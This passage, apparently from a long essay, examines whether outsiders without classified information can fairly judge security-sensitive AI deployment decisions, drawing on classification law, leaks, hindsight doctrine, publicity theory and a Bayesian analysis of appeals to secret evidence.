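# Whether Outsiders Without Classified Information Can Fairly Judge Security-Sensitive AI Deployment Decisions

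## Who holds which information about an AI deployment decision

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and the companies, and increasingly governments, decide who may use them and for what. A deployment decision is a choice to release, limit or withdraw such a model, or to put it to a particular use. An outsider is anyone who judges that choice without some of the evidence the decision-makers had. Newspaper readers are outsiders, and at times so are senior officials or the company that built the model.

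Release means making a model available for real use, though not necessarily to the public. Brundage and colleagues consider a system deployed once anyone, including the company's own staff, can put it to direct, economically relevant use, so a model may be deployed before any customer has used it. Staged access means admitting some users before others, or giving vetted users more access than the rest. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early text generator, in steps so that people could assess each version before the next, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI. Withdrawal means making a model unavailable after its release. Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 under a US export-control order, which the Commerce Department lifted after 18 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).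 Military use means that armed forces adopt a model for their own work, sometimes over the developer's objections. Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, had a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The evidence and its holders

Four sorts of evidence usually lie behind these decisions, and no single party has all of it.

Intelligence on adversaries covers what hostile states and criminals can do, what they want and which tools they already use. Government agencies hold most of it, but companies hold some because they can monitor their own systems. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A developer may have the prompts such a group entered, and an agency may know the group's identity and aims.

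Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. The developer runs most of them and keeps the results. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test models before release. In June 2026, the White House ordered a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Published scores are less informative than they look because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, whether the results hold in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

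Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as trained refusals and filters that block requests. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways past these measures, and knowledge of the results tends to be scattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before launch by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Few of the people involved would want to publish a working jailbreak, because attackers could use it as well as critics.

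An AI developer's trade secrets include how it trains its models, on what data and with how much computing power. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that material the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). At first, only the developer has this evidence, and it decides on what terms to share it.

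### How evidence stays out of sight

Classification is the most formal method of restricting access to information. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on whether they expect its unauthorised disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, several of which fit AI closely, including intelligence sources and methods, technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. The government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced by or for itself. Under that wording, a test that a company runs for its own purposes would not ordinarily yield classified results, however alarming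 they were, though the National Security Agency's score for the same model could well be classified.

Access to classified information requires an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The Obama administration defined need to know as a determination within the executive branch that the recipient requires the specific information for a lawful and authorised governmental function. A cleared official whose job does not require the information fails that test, as does a journalist or academic with good reasons for asking, unless an agency wants their help.

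The same rules forbid officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. Outsiders can do little to enforce these limits. The rule about doubt creates no right that a court can review, and agencies must encourage challenges to a marking only from people who already have lawful access. Members of the public can request a declassification review and appeal if they lose, but only if they know there is something to request. Waiting for the classification to expire is not much of an alternative, because AI can change a great deal in that time. The default term is ten years, extendable to 25, unless an official can name an earlier date, and GPT-2 did not exist ten years before Fable 5 appeared.

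The government can keep information secret without classifying it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that the government does not publish them. Outsiders could read the letter behind the June 2026 order only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later.

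Redaction removes passages from a document that is otherwise public, and the amount removed varies widely. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed part of a risk report (a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are) that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version with five passages that the public text lacked. In November 2026, Anthropic made much larger cuts to METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He explained that the details were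 commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (his full explanation is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This reason is plausible, but readers cannot test it without the details.

Confidentiality agreements restrict what people may pass on. Apollo Research, one of four organisations that began assessing OpenAI from inside in November 2026, published its terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell its readers so. Brundage and colleagues note, however, that developers typically grant access through bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees.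 Readers of the resulting reports then don't know what the writers promised to leave out. Agreements can also bind governments. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which also provides for the classified benchmark, envisages that developers will show agencies their models before release, subject to nondisclosure requirements.

The simplest way to withhold information is not to publish it. This requires no contract or stated reason, and an unpublished test, unlike a redacted one, leaves no visible sign that something is missing. The practice may also become more common. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to use some dangerous systems only in-house or offer them only to selected customers, so people who test public products won't be able to examine them. They also expect developers to publish less about risks for fear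 of helping people exploit them. Companies already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### Degrees of being outside

Most critics rely on company disclosures, press reports, and their own tests of public models. Such tests uncover many jailbreaks. Vetted security researchers can learn somewhat more because developers give them versions with fewer restrictions. However, some told RUSI that they did not understand what type of access they had or how much of a model's capability it let them assess.

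Experts whom a company invites to check a single report get much more information. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own. METR read the report with and without its redactions, and obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Such reviewers can say whether the redacted passages matter to the argument, but they know the rest of the company mainly through its answers to their questions. An evaluator may also see only part of a report. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access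 to the model, limited information and little time, which can lower both the rigour of their work and the confidence it deserves.

Since October 2026 a few evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Reuters reported that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved and must involve the company before any other substantive conversation, and none of the four organisations can read internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The restriction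 matters because an evaluator who hears only arranged conversations may never learn which questions to ask.

Cleared officials have the intelligence that all these people lack. Their clearance does not give them the company's training records, and they may not have done the analysis themselves. S&P Global reported that when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that sends "is informed" letters, was pressed on whether the bureau had made its own assessment of the Anthropic models, he said that CAISI, elsewhere in the department, handled that work. An official can therefore impose a restriction while relying on colleagues for the evidence.

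Developers can be outsiders too. Anthropic knew Fable 5 better than any government did, but it wrote in June 2026 that the order gave no specific details of the national security concern, that it had received only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Like other outsiders, the company had only partial evidence for judging the decision.

### Two meanings of "fair", and four things to judge

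People who argue about whether outsiders can judge fairly use the word in two ways. A judgment may be fair because it is likely to be correct, or because it holds the decider only to what they could have known at the time. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly and releases it, and a month later someone finds a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. A critic would be correct to conclude that the model was unsafe to release, but unfair to call the company reckless unless a reasonable test would have found the flaw. A careless release can also do no harm, in which case nobody thinks to blame the decider.

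Later events often reveal the facts a critic needs to judge a deployment decision correctly, even without access to classified records. But judging the decider fairly requires knowing what information they had at the time, which may stay secret long after those facts are public. Fairness also depends on what the decider could have known, so someone who chose not to run an obvious test is not excused by not knowing its result. Brundage and colleagues see independent audits as a partial remedy, since an audit done before the decision records what precautions were in place, and the question of reasonable care need not wait until something has gone wrong. They also want auditors to let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

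A critic can dispute a decision's facts, its procedure, its reasoning or its weighing of harms and benefits. Anthropic's June statement disputes all four within a page. On the facts, the company maintained that other public models could do what the alleged jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. Secrecy weakens this kind of objection most. If officials held undisclosed evidence of a worse attack, Anthropic's claim could be true of everything it had seen and still fail to address that attack, and the company could not discover the mistake however careful it was.

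Outsiders can often see the procedure behind a deployment decision, or see that it is missing. Anthropic complained that the order had not come through a transparent process grounded in statute. Just Security likewise criticised one-off private directives because they leave industry and the public "in the dark". It did not claim to know what threat lay behind this one, and its objection would hold even if the threat were grave. But some procedure is secret, so a critic who assumes that officials consulted no experts because they announced none is guessing.

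Anyone who has the stated reasons for a decision can assess the reasoning. Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied across the industry, would halt essentially all new releases, and a reader can assess that inference from the standard alone. Legal reasoning is especially easy to assess this way. The Harvard Law Review essay grants that the models might be controlled technology, then examines whether letting a foreigner send prompts to one amounts to exporting it. The answer depends on regulations that anyone can look up. When a government gives no reasons, critics can object to the silence but have no argument to examine.

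The remaining question is how much risk to accept for how much benefit. That is a question of values, and a security clearance gives no one special authority to answer it. Anthropic did not think a narrow jailbreak, one that works only in specific cases, justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Such judgments also depend on facts, so a critic who lacks them has to argue conditionally that even if the jailbreak does everything officials fear, the recall does more harm than it prevents. Secret evidence would undermine that argument only if it revealed a greater danger than the critic had allowed for.

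## The argument that uninformed criticism is unfair, and the replies

Officials and executives criticized for a deployment decision often reply that their critics would think differently if they had seen the evidence, as Pentagon officials have done over military AI. The reply can be an evasion, but there is a serious argument about fairness behind it. In full, the argument is that critics lack evidence that might settle the matter, and that the people they accuse cannot answer without revealing it. Its other claims are that critics judge with hindsight, learn of secret decisions mainly through leaks, and lack the skills of the institution they are judging. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

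### Missing evidence

A critic who lacks the decisive fact can reason perfectly and still get the wrong answer. Suppose a government orders a company to withdraw a model because an intelligence service has intercepted a hostile group's plan to use it against hospitals. Critics compare the model with its rivals, find it no more dangerous, and conclude that the order is arbitrary. Their comparison may be sound, but the intercept justifies the order, and it would be unfair to call the officials incompetent.

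The political theorist Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that outsiders contradict themselves if they dismiss every claim of secret evidence. Sagar discusses Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general, who defended warrantless surveillance as extremely helpful against terrorism but said he could not give examples because the programme was highly classified. On Sagar's account, citizens let governments keep secrets because they accept that some information has to stay secret, so they cannot then disregard information merely because it is secret. They need some other ground for suspicion, such as earlier bad faith.

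But the officials who keep the secret have caused the critic's ignorance, which bears on whether the criticism is unfair. We usually blame uninformed critics for not reading the report, but here officials have withheld it. If they could withhold evidence and then fault critics for lacking it, they could shield any decision from criticism by classifying the grounds for it. A post on the Blog of the APA (2026), a philosophy site, describes how such secrecy damages democracy, since people cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they are doing and why. Those who keep a secret therefore owe outsiders as full an explanation as the secret allows of what kind of evidence exists and why it must stay hidden.

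This burden is heavy for those who could release the information, such as a president who can declassify the intelligence or a company that chooses to withhold its own test results. An official who would go to prison for explaining, or a company that the government has forbidden to talk, bears little of it, and critics should direct their complaint at whoever could lift the restriction. A failure to explain does not prove that the decision was wrong, but critics may fairly point out that the public has been given no good reason for confidence in it.

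### Deciders who cannot answer

A critic can publish an accusation freely while the official who could refute it has to stay silent, so the public hears only one side. US freedom-of-information law even lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists (a "Glomar response"), because an ordinary refusal would reveal that it does. An agency that had caught a foreign group using a particular jailbreak might need to answer questions about it this way.

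However, officials can often say a good deal without giving away the secret. Sagar quotes a condition for acceptable secrecy proposed by two other political theorists, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, under which officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding the details. Citizens can then debate the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. The legal scholar Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, suggests laws that would require the executive to disclose the types of action it has taken, its reasons, and the procedures and legal authority it relied on, but not the specific content.

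Under this approach, officials who withdrew an AI model could say whether they feared cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether the problem was the model's capabilities or its safeguards. They could also name the bodies that assessed it and set a date to review the decision. The first two disclosures might hint to an attacker where to probe. The others would reveal almost nothing, and would let critics judge whether the process was reasonable.

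Sagar doubts that such requirements achieve much. Giving reasons for a secret can itself do harm, and nobody can estimate that harm in public without exposing the information. The job therefore falls to the executive, the body that citizens wanted to check. Officials can then claim that even their reasons are too dangerous to publish, or offer reasons too general to be useful. Sagar cites William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, who told Congress that disclosing a single figure for the intelligence budget would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the debate would soon expose the agencies' activities. The US government still began publishing the total in 2007.

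This objection is strong when only officials can judge the harm disclosure would do. It is weaker if someone outside their chain of command has seen the same material and can say that they are exaggerating the harm. It does not excuse withholding plainly harmless information, such as which statute an order relies on.

### Hindsight

After a decision has gone badly, the warning signs look obvious, and critics forget how many other signs pointed elsewhere. Courts have made allowance for this when judging decisions made under pressure in policing and war.

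In November 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, went into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, to buy orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham and refused to let him have the juice a friend had brought. Nothing had happened in the shop, but by the time the officers drove him home he had a broken foot and other injuries. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The test is objective, so an officer's motives do not count either way. The Court did not decide whether these officers had behaved reasonably, and sent the case back to the lower court to apply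 this standard.

The military version of this argument comes from the Hostages case, which a US tribunal at Nuremberg decided after the Second World War. Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army in Lapland when Finland made a separate peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944. His troops retreated into Norway, followed by Soviet forces, and in mid-October he lost his four best divisions, about half his strength. He knew the Soviets had ships and could land behind him, but cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. He evacuated the Norwegian province of Finnmark and destroyed its housing, roads, bridges and ports to keep a pursuing army from using them, but the Soviets did not pursue him as far as he expected.

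The tribunal, whose judgment appears in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), accepted that in retrospect the destruction might not have been militarily necessary. It acquitted Rendulic on that charge because it had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was urgently necessary. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. An official who withdrew a model because of an alarming report that turned out to be false could appeal to the same principle.

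The Rendulic rule, that a decision should be judged by the situation as it appeared to the person who made it, is sound, but it protects secret decisions less than their defenders may suppose. To apply it, the tribunal had to learn what Rendulic knew. It heard evidence about troop positions, Russian shipping and the weather, and it noted that gun emplacements and foxholes were still visible in Finnmark, which supported his claim that he expected an attack. An official who invokes the rule but refuses to show anyone what he knew is asking to be cleared without the evidence the rule depends on. He would do better to keep a dated record of that evidence than to demand trust, even if nobody could read the record for some years.

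The tribunal also refused to treat ignorance as a general excuse. It held another defendant, Wilhelm List, responsible for unlawful killings that his subordinates had reported to his headquarters, whether or not he had read the reports. A commander who received an inadequate report had a duty to ask for a better one. By analogy, a developer could not fairly defend releasing a model by saying that its managers had never opened a warning from their own testers. *Graham* allows the same kind of question. Graham's friend had told Connor about the "sugar reaction", and Graham asked the officers to look in his wallet for a diabetic decal, so asking why they did not look does not depend on hindsight.

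An honest belief in necessity does not give anyone a legal power they otherwise lack. The tribunal insisted that armies must obey the rules of war even if they lose a battle or the war as a result. Rendulic's belief helped him only because the Hague Regulations, which forbid the destruction of enemy property, make an exception where the necessities of war urgently require it. Similarly, frightening evidence could not make up for a lack of legal authority to withdraw a model.

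The strength of the comparison also depends on how much time the decision-maker has. The Supreme Court made allowance for the police because officers must often make "split-second judgments" in tense and rapidly changing circumstances, as quoted in Police1's *Graham v. Connor*. Even for the police, *Rethinking Hindsight* argues that courts have misinterpreted the decision, and it favours the broader reading of the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, two federal appeals courts. A company that spends months preparing a release has time to consult people who disagree. Officials who have just learned that attackers are using a model are closer to the police officer's position, but only until they have had time to reconsider, so a temporary order that nobody revisits loses its claim to the same allowance.

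Both cases are about blame. The tribunal said it did not need to decide whether destroying Finnmark had really been necessary, because its question was whether Rendulic was a criminal. Historians may still conclude that the destruction was pointless, and an army may use that conclusion to write better orders. Critics of an AI deployment decision may likewise use everything they have learned since, provided they are asking whether to repeat the policy.

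### Leaks

Outsiders learn of many secret decisions only through leaks, which are not a random sample. Pozen explains that unauthorised leaks typically come from people who are unhappy with what their colleagues are doing and cannot win the argument internally. For example, Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, exposed the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance by telephoning *The New York Times*. Few people contact a newspaper about a programme that works well, so a reader who judged an agency by its leaks would see mostly its scandals.

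Leaks can also be biased in the government's favor. Sagar notes that Judith Miller's anonymously sourced reports in *The New York Times* on Iraqi weapons did much to make the case for war, but nobody could find the weapons. Readers cannot check an anonymous source, so they often cannot tell which side a leak favors.

Whether criticism based on leaked material is fair depends largely on what the critic infers from it. One authentic document is enough to show that an order exists and what reasons officials gave in it, even if the order is unusual. After Bloomberg published the letter behind the June 2026 withdrawal, critics could examine its terms. They could not infer from it how often the Commerce Department sends such letters without good cause, because they had no count of the others. The department could supply that count, along with the number of orders it had later lifted. Public statistics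 on the government's use of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act are a precedent, and they reveal no targets.

Secrecy also helps produce the leaks. Pozen argues that when very few people know about a programme, a dissenter has hardly anyone to complain to and may see no alternative to going public. Sagar observes that the American public learned about warrantless surveillance, secret rendition and the interrogation methods at Guantánamo Bay from newspapers, not from formal oversight. Neither thinks this is a good arrangement. Pozen calls leaks "too unreliable, partial, and belated" to replace proper disclosure rules, and Sagar points out that no government can coherently authorise some of its staff to reveal what it has authorised others to classify. Critics should therefore be careful about generalising from leaks, but officials who withhold everything else are poorly placed to complain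 when critics do so.

### Expertise and its side effects

Intelligence agencies employ people who have spent years learning to weigh intercepts and informants. A newspaper columnist given an agency's file might misread it, so this argument about skill applies even if officials release all the evidence. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which Sagar quotes. The Court reasoned that the director of central intelligence must know "the whole picture", as judges do not, and so his decisions on secrecy deserve great deference. Deference here means accepting a decision-maker's judgment because of their position or knowledge, without checking the reasons.

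The claim holds only for the skill in question, and AI deployment decisions need several skills. Experts on a hostile group's intentions may know little about whether a given model would help it. A Semafor columnist wrote in August 2026 that there was a lot more study and knowledge of AI safety in the private sector than in government. The intelligence analyst in the hospital example may be right about the plan but wrong that withdrawing one model would stop it, because three others could do the same work. Outside security researchers could correct that mistake if they knew about it.

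Secrecy can also make experts worse at using what they know. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon and RAND Corporation analyst, later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) repeats a story from his memoir *Secrets* about advising Henry Kissinger on Vietnam in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger entered the government. Ellsberg warned him that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret, and described how they would affect him.

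Ellsberg said Kissinger would at first be exhilarated. He would then feel like a fool for having written and talked about these subjects for years without the classified information. Within a few weeks he would be used to having it and would think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn how limited and misleading it could be. By then he would have trouble learning from anyone without the clearances, however experienced, because he would listen while wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. He would also have to deceive them about what he knew, so he would think mainly about what he wanted them to believe.

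The argument begins with the thought that critics would say something else if they knew the facts. In Ellsberg's account, this thought stops officials from listening. He also said, in an interview published by the National Security Archive, that people often spend a lifetime showing they can keep secrets, and that their trustworthiness becomes so much a part of who they are that they lose sight of their duties as citizens.

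Ellsberg's testimony is one man's recollection of his own advice, and a reviewer in The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?* cautioned that his understanding of his relations with other people is open to question. The mechanism is plausible whether or not he chose exactly those words, and Pozen describes a more general version. When only a few like-minded officials know of a plan, they are more prone to groupthink, the tendency of a close group to value agreement above realistic appraisal. Outsiders with useful knowledge will not come forward, because they do not know that anyone needs it. The damage this does is hard to measure. Pozen concedes that a researcher would need to measure both the secrecy and the quality of the decisions, and could study only secrets that had eventually come out.

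Secrecy has advantages for insiders too. Officials who know their words will stay private can change their minds and consider unpopular options, and Pozen accepts that the Supreme Court's closed conferences seem to sustain reasoned deliberation. But everybody knows those conferences take place, so officials can be candid without hiding that they are deliberating. Deeks (2020) finds benefits in requiring officials to give reasons in secret, even without outside review, because colleagues, foreign allies and future administrations may read them. A cleared institution that writes down its reasoning and invites objections has a better claim to be believed than one that relies only on its access to classified information.

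### Secrets that the public can approve

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, described a conflict within democracy. Citizens need information to hold their government to account, yet some of the policies they want would fail if everyone knew the details. Part of his answer is second-order publicity, in which the public knows and debates the rules for keeping secrets without learning the secrets. The US executive order on classification is an example, since anyone can read the criteria officials use to classify documents.

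Immanuel Kant had proposed a related test in 1795: an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains why this leaves room for secret acts. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find an empty house, but that does not make the raid unjust, and they can tell everyone that they sometimes carry out surprise raids. Even the rule that lets agencies give Glomar responses can pass, as long as the public has debated the legitimate grounds for secrecy and there are procedural checks. A rule that developers will not describe a jailbreak until they have fixed it would easily pass Kant's test, but a rule that officials will classify embarrassing test results would fail.

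*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) takes the argument further. Citizens routinely accept the authority of decisions they have not examined or think mistaken, because the right people made them under the right rules. They can therefore authorise secret policies by approving the rules, without knowing what the policies contain. One objection is that citizens cannot tell whether officials have kept to the rules. The article replies that officials can be held accountable without publishing everything, for example if they disclose a secret afterwards. Sagar is less hopeful about later disclosure, because nobody can predict when a secret will become harmless and an abusive executive can keep saying it is too soon.

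Pozen classifies secrets by their depth. A secret is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence, so that nobody else can check or influence what they do. It is shallow if ordinary people know that officials are withholding something and can roughly estimate what it is. Most secrets lie between these extremes, depending on how many people know, how varied they are, how much they know and how early they find out. Pozen argues that deep secrecy makes almost all the harms of secrecy worse while seldom adding to its benefits. It also defeats the usual remedies, because nobody can file a request or a lawsuit about something they do not suspect.

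By this measure, the classified cyber benchmark the White House ordered in June 2026 is a fairly shallow secret, because the order is public. An "is informed" letter is a deeper secret if the company receiving it stays silent. The White House has also declined to publish details of its framework for testing the cyber risks of frontier models, which Semafor contrasted with the open methods for approving drugs and testing cars. Gutmann and Thompson's condition would allow the government to hide the test questions, which attackers or developers could exploit, but the standard a model has to meet looks more like the policy itself.

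The distinction does not settle every case. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government had military secrets, but Pozen doubts that this gave them any real notice of its radiation experiments on human subjects. Knowing that armed forces use AI in secret gives people just as little notice of any particular use. Condon, another legal scholar, adds that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct.

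A deep secret is occasionally the right choice. Pozen imagines health officials who find a new virus and briefly say nothing, to avoid panic while they learn how dangerous it is. Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak in a widely used model has a similar reason for silence, because just revealing that it exists would prompt attackers to look for it. Pozen finds such concealment less objectionable if the officials have clear authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, and admit what they concealed as fully and quickly as possible. A developer's silence while it repairs the flaw could meet those conditions for a few weeks, but would be hard to defend after a year.

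### How much an appeal to secret evidence should count

An outsider who accepts all this must still decide how much to believe officials who say they have evidence they cannot show. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new information, helps with this. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that an outsider gives a 50% chance that the government was justified in restricting a model. Suppose also that officials cite secret evidence in 90% of the cases where they are justified and in 60% of those where they are not, because they are bluffing or have misread what they have. After hearing them cite it, the outsider should calculate:

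P(justified, given the appeal) = (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

If half of 200 decisions are justified, and officials cite secret evidence for 90 of the justified decisions and 60 of the others, then 90 of the 150 decisions defended this way, or 60%, are justified. An appeal to secret evidence therefore gives an outsider some reason to think a decision is justified, but it doesn't settle the matter. It raises the probability by only ten points, from 50% to 60%, because officials cite secret evidence only 1.5 times as often for justified decisions as for unjustified ones.

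If an inspector can see the evidence and expose a bluff, officials with a weak case become reluctant to bluff, and the chance that they do falls from 60% to 15%. The outsider's confidence that the officials have a strong case is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.075), or about 86%. The outsider still knows nothing about the evidence, and the officials have made the same claim, but it is more credible because making it falsely has become risky. The inspector also makes silence more revealing. If officials cite no secret evidence, the outsider's confidence should drop to 20% without an inspector and to about 11% with one.

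Deference is therefore reasonable in proportion to the checks that others can apply. Pozen makes a similar argument in law, suggesting that judges give more weight to secrecy claims that several agencies have already examined. However, the calculation is quite sensitive to some of its assumptions.

| Illustrative assumption, starting from 50% | Appeals when justified | Appeals when unjustified | Outsider's estimate after an appeal |
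|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Inspector who deters bluffs | 90% | 15% | 86% |
| Officials cite secrets as a matter of routine | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Inspector, but half of the unjustified appeals are honest mistakes | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Outsider thinks it equally likely that the inspector is effective or useless | 90% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Officials hide some genuine evidence from the inspector | 60% | 15% | 80% |

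If officials cite secret evidence to defend every decision, the public has no reason to believe them, so an agency that wants to be believed should cite it sparingly. Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. An inspector who can check the files will catch officials who invented evidence, but may repeat the mistakes of officials who misread it, especially if the inspector has the same clearances and habits of mind. Someone who could repeat a test of the model would catch more of these mistakes than someone who only read the test report.

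Sagar's main objection to relying on overseers is that citizens cannot see whether overseers do their job. Senator Ron Wyden complained that most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about warrantless surveillance from the press. In the table, the confidence of an outsider who has no idea whether the inspector is any good still rises to 71%, so doubt about an inspector reduces the value of the check but does not eliminate it. Pozen thinks that the variety of people who share a secret matters more than their number, which suggests looking for an inspector who would gain from showing that the officials were wrong.

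The critic's starting estimate also matters. A critic who begins at 20% because the same officials have misled the public before should rise to 27% after an unchecked appeal and 60% after a checked one. Someone who begins at 80% should rise to 86% and 96%, so the two can reasonably disagree after hearing the same statement. An undecided person needs an inspector's check to reach the 86% that the more trusting person reaches without one, so a good record can partly substitute for an inspection. Hearing the same claim from several officials should not raise the estimate further unless they have separate evidence. Five independent appeals, each with a ratio of 1.5, would take an undecided outsider to about 88%, but appeals from five people who have read the same memo should leave the estimate at 60%.

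The model also treats a decision as either justified or not, although an outsider may believe everything officials say about the threat and still object to how they weigh it. The right action also depends on more than the estimate. A 60% chance that officials are right may be enough for a company to obey a two-week suspension while someone checks the evidence, but it is a poor basis for accepting a permanent ban, or for letting a model choose military targets, where a mistake could kill people before anyone could review it.

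## How well outsiders have judged from public evidence

The outsider in the calculation above started with a 50% estimate and adjusted it for what officials said. Real outsiders have to base their starting estimate on public evidence, and how much to trust it depends on how accurate outsiders' past estimates have been. Researchers have measured that accuracy on a large scale only for forecasts of world events. The other evidence comes from individual disputes in which the truth later came out and from a short history of guesses about AI.

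### Methods that need no secrets

Outsiders can check a claim most directly by trying to repeat the result. If officials say that a model can do something dangerous, an outsider can give the same task to publicly available models. If those models can do it too, the first one offers little uplift, meaning help beyond what other available tools already give. Outside experts tested the claims about Fable 5 in this way. The method works only if the claim is specific enough to repeat. A single success proves that another model can do the task, but even many failures don't prove that it can't, because the tester may have written worse prompts than an attacker would.

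Outsiders can also infer hidden activity from its physical or commercial traces. A company may not say how much computing power it has, but its suppliers report sales. The research group Epoch AI estimates computing power by multiplying the number of chips a supplier ships by the computing power of each chip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips. Shipments rose by about 65% in a quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips. The newer chips were more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such totals are easier to estimate than what any one company does with its share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of the leading developers at probably under half of the world total, but that figure doesn't show what they trained with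 it.

Using only a published argument, readers can check whether its conclusion follows, what a figure counts and which cases are left out. This finds only faults visible in the text, so it will miss false data in a well-constructed argument. Authors can help by marking what they have left out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a heavily redacted study of Anthropic and a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see which steps they are taking on trust.

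Finally, outsiders can forecast from open sources. A good forecaster usually begins with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and then adjusts it for the particular case. To judge whether a ceasefire will last six months, for example, they might check how often earlier ceasefires lasted that long, then consider what is unusual about this one.

### The intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments

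In 2010 the US intelligence community opened a prediction market on its classified network. Analysts could buy an option that paid out if, for example, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If an option that would pay $1.00 traded at $0.60, the price implied a chance of about 60%. The analysts traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020.

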